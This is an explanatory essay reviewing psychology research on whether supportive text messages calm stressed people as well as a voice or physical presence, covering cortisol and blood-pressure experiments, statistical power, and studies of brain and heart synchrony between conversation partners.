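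For someone texting a friend at night, the immediate effect matters more than clinic visits months later, but writing about a trauma made people feel worse at first. If a text exchange calms someone within minutes, the reply is probably doing something that writing alone does not. Testing this would require a comparison group that writes the same kind of message but gets no reply. If the comparison group did nothing, any benefit of writing could be mistaken for an effect of the reply.

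### A reminder of someone

Words may also comfort people by reminding them of someone. The evidence for this starts with a study that used photographs. In *A picture's worth*, Master, Eisenberger and colleagues (2009) recruited 25 couples and applied painful heat to the women's forearms, 84 times in all. During the heat, each woman held her partner's hand, a male stranger's hand or a squeeze ball, or looked at a photograph of her partner, a stranger or a chair. Both men sat behind a curtain. After each burst of heat, the woman rated its unpleasantness on a 21-point scale.

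The textbook page *Psych in Real Life* gives approximate results, relative to looking at a plain cross. Negative numbers mean less unpleasantness.

| | Partner | Stranger | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held in the hand | −0.5 | +1.5 | nearly +1 |
| Seen in a photograph | −1 | +0.25 | +0.1 |

The safer conclusion from this study is that a partner's photograph helped, though the study didn't establish whether it helped more or less than holding the partner's hand. Researchers often cite the study as showing that the photograph worked better, as Hooker, Campos and Pressman (2018) do in *It just takes a text*, which reports their own experiment on partners' text messages. But the difference was not statistically significant, as Scientific American's *Who says love hurts?* points out. The result also depends on what each is compared with. Holding even a ball made the pain worse than looking at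 a cross did, so holding things may have been unpleasant in itself. The partner's hand reduced unpleasantness by almost 1.5 points compared with the ball, while the partner's photograph reduced it by about 1.1 compared with the picture of a chair.

The photograph might have been just a distraction. Master and colleagues tested for this by playing random beeps, and the review *The Social Modulation of Pain* notes that the women reacted to them equally fast whichever hand or object they held. Younger, Aron and colleagues (2010), in *Viewing Pictures of a Romantic Partner Reduces Experimental Pain*, studied 15 people who were newly and intensely in love. Under moderate heat, they rated their pain at 2.4 out of 10 while looking at a picture of their partner and 3.7 while looking at one of an equally attractive acquaintance. A word game also lowered the rating to 2.4. Pain relief was associated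 with activity in the brain's reward regions when people looked at their partner's picture, but in other regions when they played the game, so the picture and the game may have relieved pain in different ways.

Just thinking of someone can have some of these effects. In *The impact of physical proximity and attachment working models*, people went through a painful cold test with their partner present, while thinking of their partner, or with neither, as a control. Blood pressure rose by similar amounts in the two partner groups, about half a standard deviation less than in the control group. But people whose partner was present reported less pain than those who only thought of their partner.

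A text message can serve as a reminder too. In *Out of sight but in mind* (2025), people about to take an exam received a supportive text from their partner, a supportive text from the research team, or no text. Partners' texts improved their mood compared with both alternatives, but did not significantly change their self-reported stress. Texts that independent raters scored as higher quality did not help significantly more, which is consistent with the benefit coming from the partner having written at all.

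This route requires an existing relationship, because a message can't remind someone of a bond they don't have. In Master's study, a stranger's face did not reduce pain. The review *An attachment theoretical perspective for the neural representation of close others* describes how people build a mental representation of a partner as the bond forms. Couples normally build it partly through touch, so neither the photograph experiments nor texts between partners can rule out that the effect depends on earlier touch.

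A stranger offering support by text can draw on the recipient's existing relationships. A counselor on a text line could ask, for example, "Who would you call if it weren't so late?" Hooker and colleagues describe an experiment in which text messages asked people to think of someone who made them feel safe. The recipients reported feeling more secure, though they may have guessed what the researchers wanted to hear. Writing about a supportive person before a stressor has also led to smaller rises in heart rate and blood pressure than writing about a casual acquaintance, according to *The Effect of Mental Activation of One's Pet Dog on Stress Reactivity*.

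### One message and three replies

Suppose the person awake at two in the morning writes, "I froze in my presentation and my manager wants to talk tomorrow. I'm sure I'm getting fired." Here are three possible replies.

| Reply | Main mechanism | Who could send it |
|---|---|---|
| "People rarely lose a job over one bad talk. She may just want to know what happened." | Reappraisal | Anyone who can think of a believable alternative |
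| "That sounds horrible. Is it more that you're scared about the job, or embarrassed about freezing?" | Affect labeling, with some empathy | Anyone, but it works only if the person considers the question |
| "I'm up too. Come over for breakfast before you go in?" | Reminder of a relationship | Someone the person is already close to |

The reply about the manager has to be plausible to help. If she fired two people last week, it will sound dismissive, and Nozaki and Mikolajczak's results suggest that it may not help much if the person is very frightened. The helper could use the answer to the question about fear and embarrassment to decide what to say next, though the question offers no solution. The invitation to breakfast doesn't address the job. It might be the most comforting of the three replies if it came from a friend, but it would be alarming from a crisis counselor.

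Friends usually mix these, and some replies use none of them. *How to Improve Others' Emotions* (Jurkiewicz, McGarrigle and Oveis, 2023) opens with an example in which a woman considers scolding an overwhelmed coworker for being so negative at work. On Nozaki and Mikolajczak's forum, replies that told people to suppress their feelings tended to get lower ratings, but there were too few such replies to be sure.

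### What text makes easier and harder

Texting gives a helper time to choose words and delete any that might do harm. Hooker and colleagues describe an experiment in which someone told people preparing a speech, "Well, I can tell that you could use some help", and then gave sensible advice. The speakers became more distressed, perhaps because the offer implied that they weren't coping.

A person who seeks support by text also can't see the supporter's face. Scientific American suggests that a photograph may soothe partly because it spares the sufferer a partner's visible worry. Being observed can also be a burden, which may be why some women felt more anxious giving a speech beside their partners. Hooker and colleagues cite research in which people's cardiovascular responses were lower when their supporters wore headphones and couldn't hear them perform. Anonymity might ease this burden further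 by letting people admit things they would hide from a friend, but it also rules out the comfort of hearing from someone they love.

People can reread a written reply. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Sahi reports that friends' reinterpretations of upsetting pictures made the pictures easier to face alone later. If written reinterpretations have the same lasting effect, rereading one later might help again, though the experiment didn't test rereading.

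The gaps between messages can hurt as well as help. On Twitter, the average dip had halved five minutes after people named a bad feeling, so a considered reply an hour later may arrive after the feeling has changed. Silence is also ambiguous, because the friend may be thinking, asleep or annoyed, and a frightened person may well assume the worst. A short "ok" can be ambiguous too, because it carries no tone of voice to show how the friend meant it.

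Text also hides signs of distress. Shu and colleagues' results suggest that a helper needs to know which emotion the person is feeling, but over text the helper has only what the person chooses to write. Someone who types "I'm fine now, thanks" may be crying, which a friend in the room would see.

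## Experiments comparing text with voice and presence

Words can change a feeling in several ways, so it is plausible that text comforts people. To measure how much comfort people lose without a voice or a face, researchers put people under stress, randomly assign them to receive support through different channels, and compare the results. Ideally, only the channel would differ, but people use channels differently. A mother who talks for fifteen minutes uses many more words than one who types for fifteen minutes, and she can hear at once whether her daughter is cheering up. If experimenters let people talk naturally, the content will vary along with the channel. They can control the content by scripting the messages, but this makes the exchange artificial.

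### Mothers on the phone and at a keyboard

Seltzer, Prososki and colleagues (2011), in *Instant messages vs. speech*, let mothers and daughters talk naturally. They put 68 girls aged 7.5 to 12 through a 15-minute children's version of the Trier Social Stress Test, then assigned them to four groups of 17. One group met their mothers, who could talk to them and hold them. The second spoke to their mothers by phone, the third exchanged instant messages with them between two laboratory computers, and the fourth sat alone. The contact lasted 15 minutes, and the researchers asked the mothers to be as supportive as possible. All the girls then watched a neutral film for an hour.

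| Contact with mother | Cortisol 30 minutes after the stressor | Urinary oxytocin |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Below baseline | Higher |
| Phone | Below baseline | Higher |
| Instant messages | Above baseline | Lower |
| None | Above baseline | Lower |

Girls who heard their mothers, in person or by phone, differed significantly on both hormones from girls who messaged and from girls who sat alone. The study detected no difference between phone and in-person contact, or between messaging and sitting alone. Seltzer and colleagues concluded that the sound of a familiar voice, not the content of the conversation, had produced the effect.

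Polyvagal theory, which gives tone of voice a central role, would predict this result, but so would any theory in which hearing one's mother is reassuring. The result gives less support to the idea that touch calms people through a separate mechanism, because girls whose mothers could hold them did no better than girls on the phone. The same laboratory had reported in 2010 that mothers' speech lowered cortisol and raised oxytocin about as much as their touch did.

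Seltzer and colleagues offer several other explanations for why instant messages worked so poorly. Girls of this age often messaged their friends, but perhaps not their mothers, and they may not have wanted to after a stressful experience. Many mothers were also much slower and clumsier with the program than their daughters. One wrote, "I type pretty slowly." A girl who asks for comfort and then has to wait for a reply may find the exchange itself stressful. The mothers' messages were also very similar. Most asked how the task had gone, said something cheerful such as "I am sure you did great!" or made small talk about dinner.

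The researchers suspect that the messages were so similar because the mothers knew someone might be monitoring them. But mothers on the phone had received the same warning, so the warning can explain the difference only if it made people more guarded in writing than aloud.

Slow typing is a more serious problem because the groups probably differed in the amount of support the girls received as well as the channel. The researchers could have asked some mothers to phone and read out messages that other mothers had typed. If girls who heard these messages calmed down more than girls who read them, the voice would be the likely reason. The experiment also can't show that the voice had to be familiar, because no girl heard a stranger's voice.

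Slow typing matters even more because of when the saliva samples were taken. *The Effects of Interpersonal Emotional Expression, Partner Responsiveness, and Emotional Approach Coping* (Kane, Wiley and colleagues, 2019) reports that cortisol in saliva reflects events about 20 to 40 minutes earlier. Seltzer and colleagues compared the baseline with a sample taken 30 minutes after the stressor. That sample would mainly have reflected the last ten minutes of the stressor and the first ten minutes of contact, in which a slow typist might have written only a few lines.

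The researchers also did not measure how comforted the girls felt. They asked only about the task, and the groups gave similar answers. A girl who read "I love you!" on the screen may have felt better without any change in her cortisol.

The oxytocin result is harder to interpret than the cortisol result. Urine collects over a long period, so a sample shows only roughly when the body released a hormone. The oxytocin in urine also comes from the bloodstream, and it is uncertain how closely it tracks oxytocin in the brain, where the hormone would presumably have to act to make a child feel safe.

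### How large an effect 17 girls per group can reveal

With 17 girls per group, the requirement of about 16/*d*² people per group gives

*d* ≈ √(16/17) ≈ 0.97,

so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation. If the true difference between phoning and messaging were 0.5, a medium effect, a simple comparison of 17 girls with 17 others would miss it about seven times in ten.

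The actual experiment was less sensitive than that. Judging from the degrees of freedom in the published tests, the researchers analyzed cortisol for 54 girls and oxytocin for 55, or about 14 per group. They also made all six comparisons between pairs of groups and rightly used a stricter significance threshold to allow for this. An effect had to be at least about 1.35 to have an 80% chance of being detected, and the observed gap between two groups had to reach about 1 to count as significant.

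Phoning and messaging differed significantly despite the strict threshold, so there is probably a real difference, but its size is much less certain. The estimated gap is a full standard deviation. Although the scales aren't identical, that is at least as much as the Trier test itself raises cortisol in Gu and colleagues' estimates. If the estimate were accurate, phoning instead of messaging would lower cortisol about as much as canceling the stress test. A good part of the gap is more likely due to the winner's curse, the tendency of statistically significant results to overestimate effects.

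The two findings of no difference are weaker evidence. Even if the girls who messaged and the girls who sat alone had the same average cortisol, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about three quarters of a standard deviation in each direction, so the experiment could have missed a moderate calming effect of messages. Likewise, a hug may have helped somewhat more than a call. Seltzer and colleagues write that instant messaging "is no substitute for spoken language" in relieving these girls' stress. Their data support the weaker claim that a call works better than messages, but don't show that messages have no effect.

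### Young adults texting friends and strangers

Experiments with people who text all the time avoid the problem of slow typing. UBC Okanagan News' *Talk—don't text—in times of stress, says UBC research* (2017) describes two such experiments by the psychologist Susan Holtzman, with 64 and 188 people aged 18 to 25. After a stressful task, participants received emotional support in person, by text message, or not at all. In both experiments, participants' mood was significantly more positive after support in person than after support by text.

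If the groups in Holtzman's experiments were equal in size, the smaller experiment had about 21 people per group and could reliably detect a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, while the larger had about 63 per group and could detect a difference of 0.5. The same result appeared in both, so chance is a less likely explanation than it would be for either alone. But positive mood is a feeling, so the result doesn't show what happened to cortisol or blood pressure.

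Unlike mood, satisfaction with a close friend's support was almost the same whether the support came by text or in person. Someone can be grateful for a friend's texts and still be in a worse mood than if the friend had been there. Asking only whether the friend had been supportive would therefore miss the difference between the channels.

Wiebe, in *In-person vs. text-based support*, used much the same design to study social anxiety. The supporter was a stranger working for the researchers in one experiment and a close friend in the other. Socially anxious people tended to prefer texting and similar channels when they wanted support in daily life. But they were more anxious after support by text than in person when the supporter was a stranger, a difference Wiebe didn't find when the supporter was a friend. Perhaps a stranger's short written reply leaves more room to imagine disapproval,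 though the experiment didn't test this. Wiebe worked at the same university as Holtzman, and the designs are so alike that the studies may share participants, so it would be unwise to count Wiebe's results as independent evidence.

Text-based support may be less satisfying partly because it involves less laughter. In *It's not (really) the medium, it's the message*, Lisi asked 237 young adults twice a day for a week about the support they had received and how they felt. People who relied more on digital channels reported less satisfaction and more negative emotion. Digital exchanges involved less laughter, which accounted statistically for part of the difference in satisfaction and positive emotion. But participants in this diary study chose their own channels, so they may have been with their best friends when they laughed and texted other people when something had gone wrong. If laughter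 does explain part of the difference, a friend who is funny in writing could close some of the gap.

A larger experiment found no difference in how good the support seemed. In *The Influence of Communication Modality on Verbal Person-Centered Supportive Conversations between Friends*, Youngvorst (2018) had 246 pairs of friends hold a supportive conversation face to face, by text or over Skype. Youngvorst also varied how "person-centered" the support was, or how far the supporter acknowledged the friend's feelings and helped the friend explore them. A supporter might tell a friend to stop worrying at the low end of this scale, and ask what the worst part had been at the high end.

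Recipients, supporters and outside raters all judged the quality of support, and none of their ratings differed significantly by channel. With about 82 pairs per channel, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 0.44. It was considerably more sensitive than Seltzer and colleagues' study but could still have missed a small effect. Youngvorst thinks the result best fits social information processing theory, according to which people adapt to a channel without facial expressions by putting into words what they would otherwise show.

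This result is compatible with Holtzman's. Rated quality is much closer to satisfaction than to mood, and friends' support by text also did well on satisfaction in Holtzman's research. People seem to judge a friend's support largely by the friend's intentions, which they can recognize in writing.

Voice may also do more for closeness than people expect. In *It's Surprisingly Nice to Hear You* (2021), the psychologists Amit Kumar and Nicholas Epley randomly assigned people to get back in touch with an old friend by phone or by email. People had expected a call to be more awkward, but it wasn't, and those who phoned felt a stronger bond afterward. In another experiment, strangers discussed personal questions by text chat, voice or video. Those who spoke felt closer than those who typed, and seeing each other made little further difference. Seltzer and colleagues likewise found that most of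 the advantage came with the voice. Kumar and Epley did not put anyone under stress, however, so their results concern bonding rather than comfort.

### Supportive texts and blood pressure

Hooker and colleagues compared text messages with different content. They recruited 75 young women in relationships and assigned 25 to each of three groups. Each woman sat alone before taking a shortened Trier test with a single judge. In one group, the women's partners texted, "Don't worry. It's just a psych study. You'll be fine :)", and later, "You could talk about how hard working you are." In another, the partners texted, "It's cold in here", and then, "I'm filling out surveys." The third group received no texts. The researchers scripted all the messages and asked the women not to reply.

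Women who received supportive texts felt more supported, loved and cared for than women in the other two groups. But their systolic blood pressure, the higher number in a reading, followed about the same course as in women who received no texts. Women who received mundane texts felt less supported than those who received supportive ones, but their systolic pressure rose less during the speech and arithmetic. It then took longer to return to normal.

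The differences were small. Hooker and colleagues fitted a curve to five readings: the last before the speech, three during the tasks and the first afterward. If the readings are numbered 0 to 4, their published coefficients imply roughly the following systolic pressures, in millimeters of mercury, for a woman with average resting pressure.

| Texts from partner | Just before the speech | Highest point | First recovery reading |
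|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 129 | 114 |
| Supportive | 119 | 131 | 113 |
| Mundane | 120 | 127 | 116 |

At the peak, women who had received mundane texts were only about 2 points below women who had received none. Their rise was smaller partly because they started slightly higher. The smaller rise and the slower recovery both follow from a flatter curve, so they are not separate findings. A flatter curve could mean that the texts reduced the stress or that they spread it over a longer time.

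Chance is another possible explanation. The difference between mundane texts and no texts was barely significant (*p* = 0.047). The researchers also tested diastolic pressure (the lower number in a blood pressure reading) and heart rate, and neither differed. With three outcomes tested, one result just under the 5% threshold isn't very surprising. The difference between mundane and supportive texts was clearer (*p* = 0.01).

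If the pattern is real, the wording of the supportive texts may explain it. They revealed that the partner knew about the speech and implied that the woman needed help with it, which could have made her feel more closely judged. She may also have felt that she ought to reply, although the researchers had asked her not to. The text "It's cold in here" either reminded her that her partner was nearby or simply distracted her, and it didn't oblige her to reply.

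These results do not show that text is a worse channel for support, because nobody in the experiment heard the same words spoken. Support given in person also often fails to help in laboratories. Bowen (2013) notes that experiments in which people receive support often find that it increases their distress and bodily reactions. Hearing a boyfriend say "You'll be fine" in person might have helped no more than reading it.

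Another small experiment compared text with presence directly. Forty-nine female students prepared for a speech while a female friend supported them in person, by text or not at all. Systolic blood pressure rose less in students whose friends texted them but was higher during recovery, much as it was with the mundane texts in Hooker and colleagues' study. Support in person had no detectable effect on the rise, but it made students feel less judged both before and after the peak of the stressful period. Texts did so only during recovery.

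Supportive texts reduced the initial rise in blood pressure in that experiment but not in Hooker and colleagues'. The friends' texts may have been better worded than the scripted ones, and texts from a friend may feel less like an evaluation than texts from a boyfriend. With 14 to 18 students per group, the difference could also be due to chance. The only result common to both experiments is that texts linked to a smaller rise were also linked to higher blood pressure afterward, so measuring only one phase would give a misleading picture.

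Kane and colleagues found a similar gap between people's feelings and their bodily responses with handwritten notes. Of their 135 participants, 66 received a note from their romantic partner before the Trier test and another after it. The partners had copied the notes from a script, adding a nickname if they liked, but the recipients believed their partners had composed them. On a seven-point scale, people who received notes rated how supported they felt at 5.9 on average, against 4.2 for people who didn't, a very large difference of about 1.2 standard deviations.

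The effect on cortisol appeared only when people had first written to their partners about their feelings, and it depended on how they usually cope with stress. Among these people, notes reduced the cortisol response in those who habitually cope by exploring and expressing emotion, and increased it in those who rarely do. The effect was significant only in people well above or well below average in this habit. If the habit follows a bell curve, about 70% of people fall in between, where the notes made no detectable difference to cortisol. The estimates for the extremes come from a small part of a group of 70, so they need replication.

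In this experiment, feeling supported did not reliably indicate feeling calm. The notes made people feel supported whether or not they usually coped by expressing emotion. But among those who seldom coped this way, people who received notes reported more anxiety and embarrassment than people who received none. Like Hooker and colleagues' texts, a kind message about an upcoming test can convey affection and also draw attention to the test.

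### A silent friend on a screen

Video falls between text and physical presence because it provides a face but no touch. In *Does the presence of a friend reduce cardiovascular response to stress*, Kambara, Mitsuishi and Harada (2024) told 46 Japanese students to prepare a speech while a close friend sat in the same room, watched silently over Zoom, or was out of sight in another room. After three minutes, the researchers told the students that they would not have to give the speech.

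Diastolic pressure rose by a similar amount in all three groups. Three minutes after the reprieve, it was back to its starting level in students whose friend was in the room and slightly below it in students whose friend was on the screen. In students who were alone, it was still nearly 6 points above its starting level. Here too, the groups differed in a bodily measure but not significantly in reported mood.

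If the result holds up, a friend can speed recovery without being physically close, touching or talking. That would favor the interpretation of social baseline theory in which people relax because somebody is available. But Kambara and colleagues analyzed only 44 students, about 15 per group, so their experiment was about as insensitive as Seltzer and colleagues'. They also tested six bodily measures, and systolic pressure and heart rate showed no such difference. In students who were alone, both had returned to their starting levels or lower while diastolic pressure stayed high, which is odd if the students were still stressed. One measure of heart rate variability recovered clearly only when the friend was in the room, though it did not differ significantly between the groups.

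Kambara and colleagues did not include a group who exchanged texts, so they can't say whether seeing the friend mattered or just knowing that the friend was there. A text such as "I'm here the whole time if you need me" could let someone know that a friend is there.

### Text compared with no contact

Someone who is frightened at two in the morning often can't get a hug. The alternative to texting may be no support at all, so texting can be well worth using even if it helps less than another person's presence.

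The best evidence on mood comes from the exam research reported in *Out of sight but in mind*, in which partners' texts helped but the researchers' did not. Vivian Zayas of Cornell University led the work, according to *Supportive texts from partners ease stress* (2025). The blog post *Short, Supportive Texts Can Help Us Cope With Stress* reports that the two studies included about 170 students, 40 of them in the first. The researchers collected messages from the students' partners in advance and sent them to the students an hour before randomly chosen exams.

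This design has two advantages over the laboratory experiments. The stress was real, and the researchers could compare the same student's mood before exams with and without a text, so differences between students could not produce the result. The students knew whether they had received a text, and some may have reported a better mood because they thought they should. But that would also apply, at least to some extent, to the researchers' supportive texts, which did not have the same effect.

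The partners had written the messages ahead of time, so they could not tailor them to how the student felt that morning. The benefit to mood therefore cannot have depended on a two-way exchange, let alone on co-regulation in the strict sense. A live text conversation might help more, since a friend who learns what the student is afraid of can address that fear. It might also help less if the friend replies slowly or carelessly.

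The evidence on how text affects the body, compared with no contact, is much less clear. Messages from mothers did not detectably lower girls' cortisol, but the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. In young women, some texts were linked to a smaller rise in systolic blood pressure but higher pressure afterward. Text may also improve only some feelings, since partners' texts before exams did not significantly reduce self-reported stress.

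There is reasonably good evidence that voice or presence adds something, based on cortisol in the girls Seltzer and colleagues studied and on mood in both of Holtzman's experiments. The evidence doesn't show the same benefit for how highly people rate a friend's support. It also can't separate the effect of hearing a voice from that of the faster and fuller conversation that speaking allows.

An experiment to separate the effects of voice and presence would have the same friend offer the same words in person, by phone or by text. A fourth group would receive no support, and the experiment would measure both cortisol and how calm participants felt. Detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between any two groups would require about 100 people in each, or 400 in all, nearly six times as many as Seltzer and colleagues recruited.

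## Recordings of two brains or bodies during conversation

Most experiments comparing text with voice and physical presence measured only the person who needed support. Co-regulation in the strict sense happens between two people, so testing for it requires recording both at once. Researchers usually look for synchrony, a statistical relationship over time between two people's behavior, bodily signals or brain activity. One research group has found synchrony between people who were texting, though it was weaker than in face-to-face conversation. The implications for comfort depend on whether synchrony calms people.

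### Biobehavioral synchrony

Much of this research builds on the work of the neuroscientist Ruth Feldman. Rowley, Ford and colleagues (2026) summarize her theory of biobehavioral synchrony in *The role of mother-youth biobehavioral synchrony during stress in predicting youth well-being*. According to her theory, when parents and children coordinate their bodily states, behavior and feelings, they strengthen their bond and the children learn to regulate themselves. For example, a mother and baby might smile at the same moments while their heart rhythms speed up and slow down together.

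Some long-term evidence fits the theory. According to *Sensitive infant care tunes a frontotemporal interbrain network in adolescence*, mothers who had responded more sensitively to their babies showed more brain synchrony with them when the children were about 12, and mothers who had been intrusive showed less. This is a correlation. The theory also mainly concerns bonds that develop over years, so it doesn't directly predict that a more synchronized conversation will calm someone faster.

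To measure synchrony, researchers record the same signal from both people, such as heart rate or brain waves, and calculate how closely the two recordings move together. Any two fluctuating signals will match some of the time, so researchers also have to rule out chance, usually by shuffling the pairs. For example, they pair a mother's recording with that of a child she never talked to and calculate the same score. If real pairs score higher than shuffled ones, something about their contact probably linked their signals.

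Shuffling the pairs doesn't show what linked two partners' recordings, because it controls only for what all the pairs had in common, such as sitting in a laboratory and typing. It doesn't control for the topic, rhythm or other particulars of one pair's conversation.

### Mothers and adolescents on WhatsApp

Schwartz, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *Generation WhatsApp*, obtained usable recordings from 65 mothers and their children, who were about 12 years old. Each pair had two three-minute conversations, in an order that varied between pairs. In one, they sat half a meter apart and talked. In the other, they sat in adjacent rooms and messaged each other on WhatsApp from desktop computers. The researchers gave them cheerful topics: planning a fun day together, a camping trip or a visit to an amusement park.

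Mother and child each wore a cap with 32 electrodes, and the researchers analyzed the first two minutes of each conversation. They focused on beta waves, which repeat roughly 13 to 30 times a second, because earlier studies had linked them to attachment. They measured coupling with the weighted phase lag index:

index = |average of *L*| / average of |*L*|

*L* (the imaginary part of the cross-spectrum) is positive when the mother's wave is ahead of the child's, negative when it is behind, and zero when the two are exactly in step. The index is close to 0 if her wave is ahead about as often as it is behind, because the values cancel out, and 1 if it is always ahead. Ignoring exact matches is useful here because both caps were connected to the same amplifier, so electrical interference could have reached both recordings at the same instant.

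The researchers divided each brain into six regions, which gave 36 possible links between mother and child. They compared each mother's scores with her own child to her average scores when paired with the 64 other children, making 4,160 shuffled pairs. Real pairs scored higher than shuffled pairs both when texting and when talking, and the difference was about as clear for each.

Schwartz and colleagues had planned to compare 16 links between frontal and temporal regions, at the front and sides of the head, across the two channels. Eight were significantly stronger face to face, and none was significantly stronger over text. The link between the two right frontal regions, for example, averaged 0.108 face to face and 0.096 over text. Such differences are small on a scale from 0 to 1 but amount to roughly half a standard deviation.

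Part of the difference may come from the amount of data rather than from presence. The index tends to be higher when it is based on less data, and the researchers had fewer clean one-second windows from face-to-face conversations (185 on average, against 203). Depending on how they combined the windows, this might have raised the face-to-face scores by around 5%, while the eight observed differences were between 8% and 14%.

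Speaking also uses facial muscles, whose electrical activity overlaps in frequency with beta waves. Schwartz and colleagues removed the muscle signals they could identify. They argue that leftover muscle activity is unlikely to explain the synchrony because pairs who exchanged more words were not more synchronized. But they counted words for just 17 pairs, too few to reliably detect a correlation unless it was very strong (about 0.63 or higher).

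Mothers and children may also have had more fun in person. In the 18 pairs the researchers compared on this, moments of shared smiling or laughter lasted more than three times as long face to face as over text. Across 58 pairs, those with longer moments of shared good mood in person also tended to show a larger increase over texting in the two brain links the researchers tested (correlations of 0.27 and 0.33).

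Schwartz and colleagues conclude that face-to-face interaction remains the superior way to connect. Their data show that it produces more coupling during happy conversations. Nobody in the experiment was distressed, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone became calmer, so the results are not direct evidence about comfort.

An earlier study by the same group, *Technologically-assisted communication attenuates inter-brain synchrony* (2022), recorded 62 mothers with children aged 10 to 14. It found nine significant links between their brains during live conversation but only one during remote conversation. The remote conversations took place by videoconference, according to Neuroscience News' *Technologically Assisted Communication May Impair Brain Development*. Mothers and children behaved about as sociably in both kinds of conversation.

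These counts don't show that video couples people less than text, because they measure different things. The nine links and the one link are those that passed a statistical threshold in each condition, whereas the eight links in the WhatsApp study are those that were stronger in person than over text. Seltzer's small experiment on girls' cortisol detected no difference between a phone call and presence, though one might have expected the call to do worse if synchrony closely tracked comfort.

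### Other reasons for two people to be coupled

Psychologists have studied bodily synchrony for about seventy years without agreeing on what it means. *Toward an Understanding of the Psychological Meaning of Physiological Synchrony* (Danyluck, Doyle and colleagues, 2026) lists interpretations that include shared attention, bonding, co-regulation and the spread of stress from one person to another. It points out that even one person's faster heartbeat can reflect threat, joy, mental effort or heat, and it is no easier to interpret two people's heart rates rising together.

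Sharing a situation can be enough to synchronize two people's bodies or brain activity. *Strangers, Friends, and Lovers Show Specific Physiological Synchronies In Different Emotional Contexts* (2019) describes a study of bodily synchrony in pairs who watched video clips together. *Coupled hearts* (Denk, Meier and colleagues, 2026) reports that friends and romantic partners in that study were less synchronized than strangers. *Neural synchrony is shaped by both relationship type and task demands* (Dolan, 2025) reports that passively sharing an experience sometimes aligned people's brain activity more than interacting did.

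A delay between the two signals doesn't prove influence either. *Physiological attunement and flourishing* notes that two people may react to the same event at different speeds, which makes one appear to follow the other. In a text conversation, one person often reads while the other waits or types, and both may be picturing the same thing, such as a roller coaster. Either the turn-taking or the shared imagery could make signals more closely coupled in real pairs than in shuffled ones, even if neither person is regulating the other.

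A simple example with invented heart rates shows why coupling and calming are different things.

| What happens | Frightened person (beats per minute) | Friend (beats per minute) | Coupled? | Calmer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They alarm each other | 80, 90, 100 | 75, 85, 95 | Yes | No |
| They settle together | 100, 90, 80 | 95, 85, 75 | Yes | Yes |
| The friend stays calm throughout | 100, 90, 80 | 70, 70, 70 | No | Yes |

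The correlation would be perfect in both coupled cases because it measures only whether two signals move together, not whether they move toward calm.

### Feeling worse together

Danyluck and colleagues describe an influential study from the 1980s in which dissatisfied couples were more synchronized during conflict than satisfied couples. According to Denk and colleagues, research since then suggests that more synchrony in pleasant situations tends to go with better relationships, while more synchrony during conflict tends to go with lower satisfaction.

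Support can go wrong in a similar way through co-rumination, in which two people keep going over a problem, its causes and how bad it feels. *Physiological synchrony in supportive discussions* (2024) reports an experiment on this with 147 pairs of friends and 113 romantic couples. The researchers measured the pre-ejection period, the time between the electrical signal for a heartbeat and the opening of the valve that lets blood out of the heart. It shortens when the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action, becomes more active.

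Partners' intervals tended to change together, more so in friends than in couples. Pairs who co-ruminated at the researchers' request showed no more of this synchrony than other pairs. In a minority of pairs, the two people's responses moved in opposite directions.

Co-rumination can still change how people feel. In Tudder, Wilkinson and colleagues' *The Intrapersonal and Interpersonal Consequences of a New Experimental Manipulation of Co-Rumination*, 172 pairs of friends discussed one friend's most stressful problem for eight minutes. The researchers told 90 pairs to go over the problem several times and "dig into negative emotions", and the rest to talk naturally. On a seven-point scale, the first group rated the conversation as more stressful and upsetting (2.62 against 1.92, a difference of about half a standard deviation). If the instructions had a similar effect in the 2024 experiment,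 the co-ruminating pairs felt worse but were no more or less coupled.

Co-rumination is also linked to some good outcomes. In Tudder and colleagues' experiment, friends who were listening to a problem felt more understood and cared for when the pair co-ruminated. *It Takes Two to Co-ruminate*, a study of 85 pairs of friends, found that pairs who spent more time stuck in co-rumination saw each other as more responsive and the problem as closer to being solved. When people talk in person, feeling supported and feeling less stressed don't always go together, as in some of the experiments with text messages and notes.

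### Calming without extra synchrony

Denk and colleagues found that couples' heart rates were less synchronized when one partner had just been stressed than when neither had. In 38 of the 75 couples they studied, one partner held a hand in ice water for three minutes in front of a camera while the other, in a separate room, did an easy version of the task and didn't know about the ice water. The couples then sat facing each other in silence, walked together with breaks for hugs, and talked freely. If synchrony were the main way people calm one another, it should be easy to find after one of them has been stressed. The experiment shows that presence and even touch don't guarantee much synchrony, but it didn't test whether synchrony would have helped the stressed partner.

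Brown, West and Sanchez (2021), in *Emotional Empathy in the Social Regulation of Distress*, came closer to measuring synchrony together with calming. They paired 140 women who had never met and randomly chose one woman in each pair to undergo stress. That woman watched disturbing film clips alone, took a short version of the Trier test while her partner watched, and then spent 16 minutes telling her partner about painful experiences. Before coming to the laboratory, the women had completed a questionnaire on how strongly they tend to share other people's emotions.

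Women with more empathic partners showed less sympathetic arousal during both the Trier test and the conversation. They also reported less negative feeling about the conversation, but not about the test. Neither how likable the partner seemed nor how good she was at seeing other people's perspectives predicted lower arousal.

To measure synchrony during the conversation, Brown and colleagues divided it into 30-second steps and fitted an equation for each woman:

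her arousal at the next step = *a* + *b* × partner's arousal now + *c* × her own arousal now

The coefficient *b* measures how closely her arousal follows her partner's. The equation includes her own current arousal so that a state that simply persists isn't counted as her partner's influence. On average, *b* was slightly above zero, so the women were coupled, but empathic listeners were no more coupled to their partners than other listeners. Something else about them seems to have helped, perhaps an expression or manner that made their partners feel less judged.

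With only 70 pairs, the researchers could have missed a modest relationship between empathy and synchrony. They also could not assign women to be empathic, so another trait that goes with empathy may have produced the calming. Still, the result fits Rowley and colleagues' suggestion that a parent who stays calm while a child becomes upset may be better able to help than one whose body follows the child's.

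Rowley and colleagues' own findings were mixed. They recorded 173 mothers and children while the children attempted puzzles they didn't know were unsolvable. When a breathing-related measure of heart rate variability followed a similar course in mother and child, the child tended to report more positive feelings afterward. The mothers of these children also tended to report more symptoms such as anxiety and sadness in them, but fewer behavior problems. Most of the other associations the researchers tested were not significant.

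### A partner without a body

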